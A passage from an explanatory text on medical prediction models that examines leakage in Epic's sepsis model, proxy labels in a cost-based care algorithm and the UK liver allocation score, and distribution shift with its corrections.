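| Received timely antibiotics | 660 | 1,025 | 39% |
| Did not | 183 | 684 | 21% |

The model was nearly twice as likely to flag patients whom doctors treated promptly as patients whom they did not. A score that follows clinicians' suspicions would be expected to show this pattern, but it could also arise because obvious cases are easier for both doctors and models to recognize. Either way, the hospital would have had to deal with 6,971 flagged stays to reach 183 patients whose treatment was late, or about 38 stays per patient.

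Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to miss few cases, and that the 183 patients were the kind the model was meant to find. The threshold objection is fair about the number of alerts, but it doesn't explain the AUROC of 0.63, which is the same at any threshold. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, thought the two sides had defined the onset of sepsis differently, and did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

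### Scores from before the first order

The 2021 study counted every score up to the onset of sepsis, by which time many patients were already being treated. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how well the model performed before clinicians had acted. In 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, they looked for the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (lactate in the blood rises when tissues are short of oxygen). In 85% of the stays with sepsis, one of these orders came before the patient met the definition of sepsis. They then took each patient's highest score in each of three periods.

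| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The result in the top row could lead a hospital to think it had an excellent model. Only the bottom row measures whether the model warns staff before they have acted, and there the model performs no better than chance.

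Blood culture orders mattered more than fluid orders. When Kamran and colleagues excluded only the scores from after a blood culture order, the AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.61 when they did the same for fluids. Doctors tend to order cultures when they strongly suspect an infection, so this fits the idea that the model relied on their suspicion. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, who led the work, says she suspects that some of the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion" of sepsis.

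The caution is justified because part of the drop has another explanation. Early in a stay, the record contains less information and the patient may be less ill, so prediction is harder for any model. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If that drop of 0.09 is a fair measure of how much harder the earlier task is, it accounts for more than half of the Epic model's drop of 0.15. Both models ended up near chance, however, so neither could fall much further. Mirugwe's claim that the Epic model "had learned clinician suspicion, not physiology" is stronger than the data can support. Leakage is still the likely cause of some of the drop, but the evidence is indirect. A direct test would be to retrain the Epic model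 without clinicians' orders and change nothing else.

### The first version in live use

Both Michigan studies analysed past scores, whereas *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined live alerts across 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston in 2023. An alert counted as correct if sepsis followed within six hours. By that measure, sensitivity was 14.7% and PPV was 7.6%. The sensitivity calculation left out septic patients whose alert came at some other time, which raised the result. With those patients included, only 10% of sepsis cases came within six hours after an alert.

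The median warning time was zero minutes. In half of the septic patients who had an alert, it appeared after sepsis had begun. Because the alerts were live, some may have prompted the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis, so they can't fully separate the model's detections from its effects on care. Most of the patients were Hispanic or Black, and the researchers think that differences from the population Epic trained on contributed to the poor results, though they did not test this.

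A randomised trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland, however, found a benefit from the first version. According to Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* (2021), the hospital showed the alerts for some emergency patients and silenced them for others between August and December 2019. Among the 598 patients analysed, those with visible alerts received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. They also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. Hospital Healthcare reports no significant difference in hospital deaths or length of stay.

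Yasir Tarabichi, who led the trial, argues that validation studies measure how well a model performs, when what matters is how well a doctor performs with it. This is a good argument, since a late alert can still help a doctor who ordered tests but was called away before starting treatment. But the trial does not isolate the model's contribution, because pharmacists also received the alerts. Messaging a pharmacist whenever a doctor ordered a culture might also have sped up antibiotics, without any prediction.

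The first version's average performance across many hospitals was poor. The meta-analysis *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) gave the sepsis model a pooled AUROC of 0.65, below the range that Epic had reported, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. But in August 2025 Epic had told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version, while 95 were using the second.

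### What changed in version 2

Epic released the second version in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* describes internal documents showing that the new version is trained on each hospital's own data, uses a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset, and relies less on antibiotic orders. Epic also replaced the logistic regression with the tree ensemble.

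In a study of 227,091 encounters, Wong and colleagues repeated the test that the first version had failed. They moved the cut-off at each of the four health systems to the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

| Health system | AUROC before sepsis definition met | AUROC before first order | Median warning before first order |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 hours |
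| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 hours |

The warning times cover only septic patients whom the model flagged. Even so, the AUROC hardly changes, whereas the first version's fell to 0.47. Part of this difference comes from which patients were studied. Kamran and colleagues studied inpatients, while the newer studies also include emergency visits after which patients went home, and most of those patients are easy to rank as low-risk. At the Boston-area hospitals in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 68% of encounters were of this kind. The second version had an AUROC of 0.89 over all encounters but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department.

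Wong and colleagues also ran both versions on the same patients, which is a fairer comparison. The second version performed better at every site and threshold. The first had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14%, about half the second's. Because all four sites had tuned the second version on their own patients, the effect of local tuning can't be separated from that of the new inputs, labels or algorithm.

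*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* provides weak evidence that some dependence on clinicians remains in a locally trained second version of the model, which ran silently on 198,494 encounters. When sepsis was defined as in the model's labels, excluding scores from after a culture or antibiotic order made no difference, but excluding those from after the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. The drop may not be due to leakage alone, because a summary measure of precision rose at the same time, from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that the restriction also changed which patients were being compared.

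The second version also has a gap at the start of a visit. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores are unstable. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. At the University of Michigan, this removed 30% of all septic stays. A sensitivity of 60% among the remaining septic stays means detecting about 42% of all septic stays there.

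### Counting patients or counting predictions

The comparisons above count each patient once. Tuttle and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.86 per patient but 0.62 per prediction, and they attribute part of the gap to how the per-patient method selects scores.

Suppose a woman spends three days in hospital and gets a new risk score every hour. The model raises ten alerts in the first two days, when she has no sepsis, and four in the eight hours before sepsis begins. In the per-patient analysis, Tuttle and colleagues used only a septic patient's highest score from those last eight hours, so she would count as one success and her ten false alerts would be ignored. In a per-prediction analysis, she would contribute four correct alerts and ten false ones.

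For patients who never developed sepsis, the per-patient analysis used the highest score from the whole stay. The median length of these stays was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so there was little time for a false alert. Clinicians also cannot know in advance which eight hours will precede sepsis. Tuttle and colleagues conclude that the per-patient AUROC mixes two time spans and does not correspond to any decision a clinician faces.

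Other evaluations of the model found AUROCs higher than 0.62, though. With the same eight-hour horizon, the locally trained version in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* had a per-prediction AUROC of 0.84, and Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.85 with a 12-hour horizon. Tuttle and colleagues used the version Epic ships before local tuning, which probably explains some of the difference.

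They also used a stricter method, calculating performance separately for each hour after admission and then averaging the results, so the model had to rank patients who were at the same point in their stay. In their data, 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission, and scores were much more likely to cross the threshold in the first two hours than later. An analysis that pools all hours can therefore reward a model for giving high scores early, much as pooling two hospitals rewarded the pneumonia models for recognising the hospital.

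Tuttle's and Wong's groups agree more closely on the burden of alerts, with per-prediction PPVs between 3% and 5% over 8 to 12 hours. Whether to count per prediction or per patient depends on how the hospital uses the score. If a nurse reviews a list of high-risk patients once a day, the per-patient PPV of 13% to 26% is a reasonable guide to the workload. For pop-ups that interrupt whoever has the chart open, the per-prediction PPV is closer to what staff experience.

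Other sepsis models show a similar decline. *A methodological systematic review of validation and performance*, which covers 91 studies, reports a median AUROC of 0.886 for predictions made six hours before onset, but 0.783 when researchers tested models on outside data over the whole stay. In the same review, the median utility score, which rewards timely alerts and penalises late and false ones, fell from 0.381 on the builders' own data to −0.164 on outside data. On the usual version of this scale, an aid that never raises an alert scores zero.

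### Sepsis Watch and TREWS

Two rival systems have better records than the first Epic model. Duke University's health system built Sepsis Watch, a neural network that tracks a patient's measurements over time. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 encounters at Summa Health's emergency departments. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at the four sites, with little sign of the drop that often occurs when a model is used at a new hospital.

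Good performance at other hospitals does not rule out leakage, just as it did not rule out reliance on chest drains. *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*, the 2020 study of the Duke model, lists medication among the training data and counts a patient as septic only if a clinician ordered a blood culture. Doctors at other hospitals order cultures for much the same reasons as doctors at Duke, so a model that relied on doctors' behaviour would probably transfer well. A high AUROC also does not show that patients benefit. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, which describes the system's introduction at Duke, gives no data on its clinical effects.

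*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that TREWS, the Johns Hopkins system, monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and that the main analysis covered 6,877 septic patients whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics. Limiting the analysis to these patients avoids the worst of the timing problem in the Epic studies. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), according to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*.

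All of these patients had an alert, so the analysis compares quick responses with slow or absent ones, not hospitals with and without TREWS. Response times also weren't randomized. Clinicians may confirm an alert sooner on a quiet shift, or when the patient has a textbook infection that responds well to treatment, and adjustment can correct only for recorded differences.

TREWS's alerts also look more precise than Epic's. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* gives a sensitivity of 82% and reports that clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. That 38% is not directly comparable with Epic's PPV of 13% to 26%, because it comes from the judgments of clinicians who had seen the alerts, while researchers calculated Epic's figure from a fixed definition. At clinicians' request, the deployed version of TREWS also waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting,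 which would reduce false alarms but shorten the advance warning. TREWS also learns from clinicians' behaviour over time. Using that information can be reasonable, as long as the alert still arrives early enough to make a difference.

### When treatment hides the danger

If an alert prompts staff to treat a patient promptly and sepsis never develops, the record shows worrying signs followed by a good outcome. A model later trained on enough such records could learn that the signs are harmless. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* warns of such feedback loops when builders retrain a model that has already changed practice.

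Treatment can hide danger in this way even without an alert. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe the best-known example in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. In the 1990s, an American research project trained several kinds of models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. But another model, trained on the same data, consisted of readable rules, and one of them was that asthma lowers the risk of death.

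The pattern in the data was real. Patients with asthma who came in with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the care was so effective that fewer of them died than other pneumonia patients. What the hospital needed to know, however, was how patients would fare at home. Write *Y* for death and *x* for the patient's characteristics. The model estimated

$$P(Y \mid x,\ \text{usual care})$$

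while the decision depended on

$$P(Y \mid x,\ \text{sent home}).$$

The two may be close for most patients, but they are far apart for patients with asthma, because usual care for them meant intensive care. More records of the same kind would only have made the wrong estimate more precise. The estimate would also have matched the outcomes of held-out patients, since they had received the same care.

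The project's researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients and chose a simpler logistic regression. They could have corrected the asthma problem, but they worried that the networks might contain similar patterns that nobody had noticed, and they had no way of reading them. Because the networks never reached patients, this counts as an audit finding. The explanation relies on doctors' knowledge of how hospitals treated asthma, since withholding intensive care to test it would be unethical.

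### Whose understanding would have helped

The asthma rule clearly shows that the model lacked understanding. Any doctor knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and would ask why the data showed the opposite. The builders had access to that knowledge, and it prevented harm because one of their models was readable enough for someone to spot the rule.

A doctor looking at the same record as the first Epic model would recognise an antibiotic order as a sign that a colleague already suspected sepsis, and would see no point in warning that colleague. But an order is also a good clue to whether a patient has sepsis, and the model was trained only to predict sepsis as the labels defined it. A more sophisticated algorithm with the same inputs and labels would also have scored better by using the orders. Most of the responsibility for the leakage therefore lies with the builders, who chose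 antibiotics as an input and tied the time of onset to clinicians' actions. Buyers could have caught it by comparing the time of each alert with the time of the first order, using records they already had.

Even without leakage, the model might not have given much warning. Kamran and colleagues' comparison model, which used no orders, did no better than chance before treatment began. Doctors at the bedside were ordering tests for the same patients, perhaps because they could see that someone looked grey or confused. The structured record may not contain such signs, and to the extent that the data were missing, no amount of understanding would have helped the model.

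The second version shows that builders can fix much of this by making better choices, although nobody has established which change helped most. Its low PPV is a separate problem. At MetroHealth, where 1.8% of stays involved sepsis, the model wrongly flagged about 4% of patients without sepsis. For half of its flags to be correct at the same sensitivity, that rate would have to fall to about 1.1%. Better inputs or a better model might achieve this, but raising the threshold alone would not, because the model would then miss more cases.

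The second version's labels still depend on clinicians. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected, and who therefore had no culture or antibiotics, counts as healthy in training and in most of the evaluations. If the model flagged such a patient, the alert would count as a false alarm. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their study leaves out septic patients who never received treatment, and they describe manual review by physicians as the standard that automated definitions only approximate. Reviewers would have to read the charts of some untreated patients to find out whether an aid catches what doctors miss.

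## Models trained to predict the wrong outcome

The labels for Epic's first sepsis model came from billing codes, which are only a stand-in for sepsis. Builders often train models on such a proxy target, a measurable outcome used as the label in place of the one that matters, because the outcomes that matter most, such as a patient's need for care, are hard to measure. A model can predict a proxy target accurately and still direct help away from the people who need it most. Fraud models trained on past investigations carry the same risk.

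### Equal need and unequal spending

Suppose a health system can offer extra nursing support to 30 of its 200 patients. The patients belong to two equally ill groups of 100. Group A can reach clinics easily, and the system spends $3,000 a year on each chronic condition its members have. Group B lives farther away and goes less often, so the system spends $2,000 a year on each of its members' conditions.

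| Chronic conditions | Patients in each group | Yearly cost per patient, group A | Yearly cost per patient, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | $15,000 | $10,000 |
| 4 | 20 | $12,000 | $8,000 |
| 1 | 70 | $3,000 | $2,000 |

The builders have good records of cost and no agreed measure of need, so they train a model to predict cost. Suppose it predicts every patient's cost exactly. All 30 places go to group A. The ten sickest patients in group B get no support, while 20 people with fewer conditions do. If the system had ranked patients by number of conditions and drawn lots to break ties, each group would have received about 15 places.

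Checking the model against its label would not reveal the problem. Write *R* for the score, *C* for cost and *H* for the number of conditions. At any score that occurs in both groups, the model is perfectly calibrated for cost:

$$E[C \mid R, A] = E[C \mid R, B]$$

But a score of $12,000 means four conditions in group A and would mean six in group B, so at equal scores

$$E[H \mid R, A] < E[H \mid R, B].$$

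### The care-management algorithm

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found this pattern in commercial software that American hospitals and insurers used to help choose patients for care-management programmes. These programmes give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people a year.

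The researchers had the model's inputs, scores and label, along with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The model used a year of insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict total medical spending the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

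Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. Among the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than White patients with the same score. The difference arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and doctors' bias all reduce the care Black patients receive, though they can't tell from their data how much each contributes.

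The researchers simulated the effect on selection by comparing White patients just above the cut-off with Black patients just below it. They swapped the two whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps relied on the conditions patients turned out to have, which are not available to any model in advance, so we should not expect a retrained model to reach 46.5%.

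Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three models of their own in the same way, each on a different label. The table shows the share of each outcome that came from patients in the top 3% of scores.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of emergency and hospital costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
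| Emergency and hospital cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models perform similarly on most of these outcomes, but the Black share nearly doubles from the first model to the last. Since only the label changed, this is experimental evidence that the label caused the difference. Cost was an understandable choice, because the programmes exist partly to save money and most of the industry used the same label. But they work mainly by preventing emergencies, so even a hospital that cared only about savings might have done better with the second label.

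Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. The difference could be chance (*p* = 0.83). Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own records and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer then tried a label that combined health with cost, changing nothing else in the model, and the excess fell by 84% to 7,758. This figure describes a trial on stored data, not what hospitals went on to use. The two teams planned to put a better label into a future version.

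### Livers and the five-year limit

Cost is not the same as need. The British system for allocating donated livers used a suitable quantity, survival, but measured it over too short a period.

Since March 2018, a national scheme has offered most livers from donors who die of brain death to the compatible patient with the highest Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the aims as more years of life gained from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. The agency's methods paper, *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), defines the score as a patient's estimated five-year survival with a particular liver minus estimated five-year survival on the list. In symbols, if *S*(*t*) is the predicted chance of being alive after *t* years,

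$$\text{score}=\int_0^5 S_{\text{transplant}}(t)\,dt-\int_0^5 S_{\text{list}}(t)\,dt.$$

Each integral is the time the patient can expect to live within the next five years, and excludes any time after that. For example, a woman of 30 who would live three years without a new liver and 35 with one would gain 32 years. A man of 65 who would live one year without a new liver and 13 with one would gain 12. But within the five-year window, she gains two years and he gains four, so he gets the liver.

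For patients assessed at Edinburgh's transplant unit, the formulas predicted a median survival on the waiting list of 263 days for those aged 60 or over and 861 days for those aged 25 to 49. Predicted survival after a transplant was almost identical, at 1,599 and 1,573 days out of a possible 1,826. Nearly all the difference in score therefore came from how soon patients were predicted to die without a transplant. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues call this ironic, because the case for the new score was that it would also take account of survival after the operation.

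The designers chose five years because they lacked longer follow-up data. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group objected through official channels that the limit would underestimate the benefit to younger patients. Later figures fit that warning. According to TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm*, which cites the BBC, younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60.

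The Financial Times quoted a liver specialist as saying nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 through other routes. Those figures disprove the specialist's claim as stated, but they don't show whether the score undervalues what younger patients gain.

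Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, report that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years without any harm to survival after transplant. The longer record is more mixed. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list ranged from 6% to 12% in the years after the change, compared with 10% to 11% before. The scheme also replaced regional lists with a national one, so the score may not explain all of any improvement. And because the score mostly measures urgency, it is better suited to reducing deaths on the list than to the separate goal of adding years of life.

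### Why cancer patients ranked low

Patients with liver cancer had a separate problem. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) added a tumour to simulated patients with chronic liver disease. This raised the patients' predicted survival without a transplant, roughly doubling it when the tumour was small, and lowered their chance of being offered a liver. In the scheme's first three years, cancer patients were 1.58 times as likely as those with chronic liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated.

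The score uses separate formulas for patients with and without cancer, fitted to separate records. The original cancer formula for survival on the waiting list drew on only 660 registrations, compared with 3,859 for other patients. Few patients stay on the list for more than two years before they have a transplant, die or are removed, so there was little information about the later part of the five-year window. The statisticians also found that the predicted survival curve changed a lot depending on which year of registration they used as the baseline.

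One defence of the score, cited in a reader's comment on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, is that some cancer patients have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. The records give the first point some support. Median bilirubin, a pigment that builds up in the blood when the liver fails, was 21 in the cancer group and 57 in the other. But the formulas already take bilirubin into account, and Attia and colleagues changed only the tumour. Adding a tumour should not have lengthened anyone's predicted life.

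NHS Blood and Transplant tested 14 versions of the score on a year of past patients. In the agency's November 2021 results paper, cancer patients made up 21% of the list but came top for only 5% of livers under the original formulas. The version its working group recommended raised this to 15%. That version replaced the unreliable survival curves with ones based on published research, which for cancer came from patients who had been suitable for a transplant but never had one. The agency updated the score in October 2022.

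The recommended revision kept the five-year limit. The agency estimated that it would produce about 5% fewer patient-years of life than the original, with practically the same number of deaths. The working group preferred it because the original gave cancer patients too little priority. Cancer patients also tend to be older, so the revision shifted livers further towards older people. In the simulation, patients aged 60 or over received 45% of the livers, compared with 38% in practice that year, although they made up 33% of the waiting list.

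In 2025 the agency held a wider review. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response with other patient charities, asked the agency to look beyond five years and to count quality of life. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that often begins in early adulthood. According to the charity's later statement, *NLOS*, the review's draft report recommended a simpler score, an appeals process, and an end to using age as an unadjusted variable.

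Removing age may not be enough, since other inputs can carry much of the same information and the model would still predict the same outcome. The American model did not use race as an input. Narayanan and colleagues prefer better data or an explicit constraint on the ages of recipients. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the 2023 criticism, would jointly lead its implementation.

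### Would a better model have noticed?

The American model's task was to forecast spending, and a nurse who did that job well would also have given a low rank to a woman on whom little had been spent. If the nurse were choosing patients for extra support, she would not assume from the low spending that the woman was healthy. Under the usual squared-error penalty, the best possible prediction from inputs *X* is *E*[*C* | *X*], the expected cost given those inputs. More data and a better algorithm bring a model closer to that value, even where it is a poor guide to need. Obermeyer and colleagues write that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health." Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group in their own cost model, which was fitted to the hospital's patients, and 17.7% in the commercial model, although the two models differed in other ways.

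The same reasoning applies to the five-year limit, since a liver specialist who estimated survival within five years perfectly would still undervalue a young patient's gain. In both cases it was mainly the designers who lacked understanding, and a model with a better grasp of medicine would probably repeat the error if they trained it on the same label. The cancer error is different because any liver specialist would have rejected the idea that a tumour prolongs life. There the formulas themselves failed the test, and the designers missed a contradiction that a simple simulation could expose.

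A sufficiently capable system might well have pointed out both flaws if it had known the relevant facts and been able to comment on its assignment. The flaws could be seen before anyone had results. The patient group could tell from a description of the liver score alone what the limit would do, and researchers had known for at least two decades that American medicine spends less on Black patients with the same needs.

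However, it would have to be a different kind of system or have a different job, because a model that returns only a number cannot report a problem with the label, however much it has learned. Someone would also have to act on the report. In the British case, people objected, but the limit went into use anyway. PSC Support complains that even changes the agency's advisers had agreed on remained unimplemented for more than five years.

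Even a capable system might not be able to determine which outcome the score should predict instead. Livers would go to different people depending on whether the goal was to save the most years of life, prevent the most deaths on the waiting list or relieve the worst suffering, and medical knowledge alone does not settle which goal should come first. A system could point out that the score did not match its stated aim, as could a buyer who reviewed the training label before purchase, but the health service would still have to decide which goal the score should serve.

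## Changes in patients, equipment and practice after training

The liver score was flawed from the first day. Other models work well at first and become unsafe later, even though nobody has altered them, because the patients, the equipment or the habits of the staff have changed since training. These changes are all distribution shifts, but they have different remedies, and the remedy for one can make another worse.

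### Four kinds of shift

Write *X* for a model's inputs, such as an X-ray or a set of laboratory values, and *Y* for the outcome, with *Y* = 1 if the patient has the disease. The data can be described in two equivalent ways:

$$P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)=P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$$

Researchers classify a shift by which of these factors has changed. They treat a change in measuring equipment separately, because the patient's true state, *Z*, stays the same while the recorded input, *X*, changes from *m*(*Z*) to *m*′(*Z*).

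| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | $P(X)$ | $P(Y\mid X)$ | A hospital takes in older patients, but the risk at a given age is as before |
| Prevalence | $P(Y)$ | $P(X\mid Y)$ | The disease becomes rarer, but those who have it look the same |
| Relation between input and outcome | $P(Y\mid X)$ | Sometimes $P(X)$ | A new drug saves patients whose test results used to mean death |
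| Measurement | $m$ | $Z$ and its link to $Y$ | A new scanner makes sharper images of the same tissue |

A model that had learned $P(Y\mid X)$ exactly would stay accurate if only the inputs changed. Real models only approximate it, and they tend to be least accurate for kinds of patients who were rare in training. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, reviewed six models for CT and MRI scans and found a median drop in AUROC of only about 0.03 on outside data. But when one model for detecting neck fractures was used on a group of older trauma patients, its specificity fell from 94% to 70%, while its sensitivity stayed at about 85%. Age-related changes in the spine may explain the drop, though nobody tested that.

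A change in the relation between input and outcome is harder to handle, because what the model learned is no longer true. Fraudsters can cause such a change deliberately by learning what a model flags and avoiding it. The people who record the outcomes can cause much the same effect by changing their criteria.

Most real shifts involve several changes at once. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) took a sepsis model trained on American intensive-care records and ran it on 40,132 admissions in Berlin. Its AUROC was 0.84 on American test patients and 0.67 in Berlin. The patients, treatments and sepsis label all differed. The American label required a culture test, but the Berlin data had no culture results, so the researchers used at least three days of antibiotics instead. The model's inputs also included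 whether staff had measured each value, which partly reflects local habits. Nobody can say how much each difference contributed to the 0.17 drop.

### Correcting a score for a new prevalence

A pure change in prevalence is the easiest shift to correct. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a patient with findings *x* has the disease are

$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid x)}{P(Y=0\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid Y=1)}{P(x\mid Y=0)}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

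where π is the prevalence. The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common these findings are in sick people than in healthy ones. If only the prevalence changes, from π to π*, the likelihood ratio stays the same and

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{\pi^{*}/(1-\pi^{*})}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose a model learned from data in which 10% of patients had the disease, and it gives a woman a risk of 30%. Her odds are 3 to 7, or 0.43. If she attends a clinic where the prevalence is 2%, the correction multiplies her odds by (2/98)/(10/90), or 0.18, which gives 0.079, a risk of about 7%. Without the correction, a clinic that treats everyone above 10% would treat her. (Kina and Petersen's correction for shortcuts is the same formula, applied to groups of patients within one data set.)

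If a disease becomes less common but sick and healthy patients each look the same as before, the AUROC doesn't change, and neither do the sensitivity and specificity at a given score threshold. Only the calibration and PPV get worse.

Correcting a model's predicted risks for a new prevalence works only if its likelihood ratios stay the same. When a model trained in a hospital is used in a general practice, disease is not only less common but also milder, because people see their own doctor first. The likelihood ratios learned in the hospital then no longer apply, and the corrected risks can still be wrong. The clinic also has to know its own prevalence, which requires reliable diagnoses for a representative sample of its patients.

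### New scanners and new software

A new scanner can change a model's scores even when the prevalence of disease stays the same. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, trained a network to find breast cancer on mammograms. They set its threshold on images from Hologic machines, at the point where sensitivity equalled specificity, and then applied it to images from three other manufacturers' machines. The AUROC held up on all three, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted substantially.

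The shift was severe on an IMS Giotto machine used in Hungary. Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) was only 0.295 at the aid's official threshold. An index of zero means a model flags healthy women as often as women with cancer, so the aid separated the two groups poorly at that threshold, although it still ranked women well by cancer risk.

The researchers' remedy needs no diagnoses. It replaces each score from the new scanner with the score that held the same rank on the old one. If a woman's 0.60 is higher than 95% of scores on the new machine, and the 95th percentile on the old machine was 0.40, her score becomes 0.40. In symbols, with *F* for the share of scores at or below a given value,

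$$s'=F_{\text{old}}^{-1}\big(F_{\text{new}}(s)\big).$$

This method raised Youden's index on the Giotto images from 0.295 to 0.651, and mammograms from about 250 women were enough to fit it. On the Siemens and GE machines, it restored the intended balance between missed cancers and false alarms, but the index hardly changed (from 0.599 to 0.594 on Siemens and from 0.644 to 0.640 on GE). The method doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't improve the AUROC. It would therefore do little for a model that could no longer tell tumours from healthy tissue.

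It also can't account for a real change in prevalence, because matching the old distribution forces the aid to flag the same share of women as before. If a clinic really had twice as much cancer, the method would lower the extra high scores as if the scanner had caused them. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore assume that prevalence is roughly stable, and advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unknown. The prevalence correction instead assumes that images of sick and healthy patients look the same as before and only their proportions have changed. A change in scanner or in prevalence could raise the average score, so somebody has to find out which happened before choosing a correction.

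Software changes can have the same effect as hardware changes. When the researchers simulated an update by sharpening the images, the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed immediately. In *The impact of updated imaging software*, Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025) studied a real update to ultrasound software that measures the stiffness of breast lumps. Physicians had measured the same 385 patients with both versions, so only the software differed. The average reading rose from about 3 to almost 5 metres per second with the new version (stiffer tissue carries the sound wave faster).

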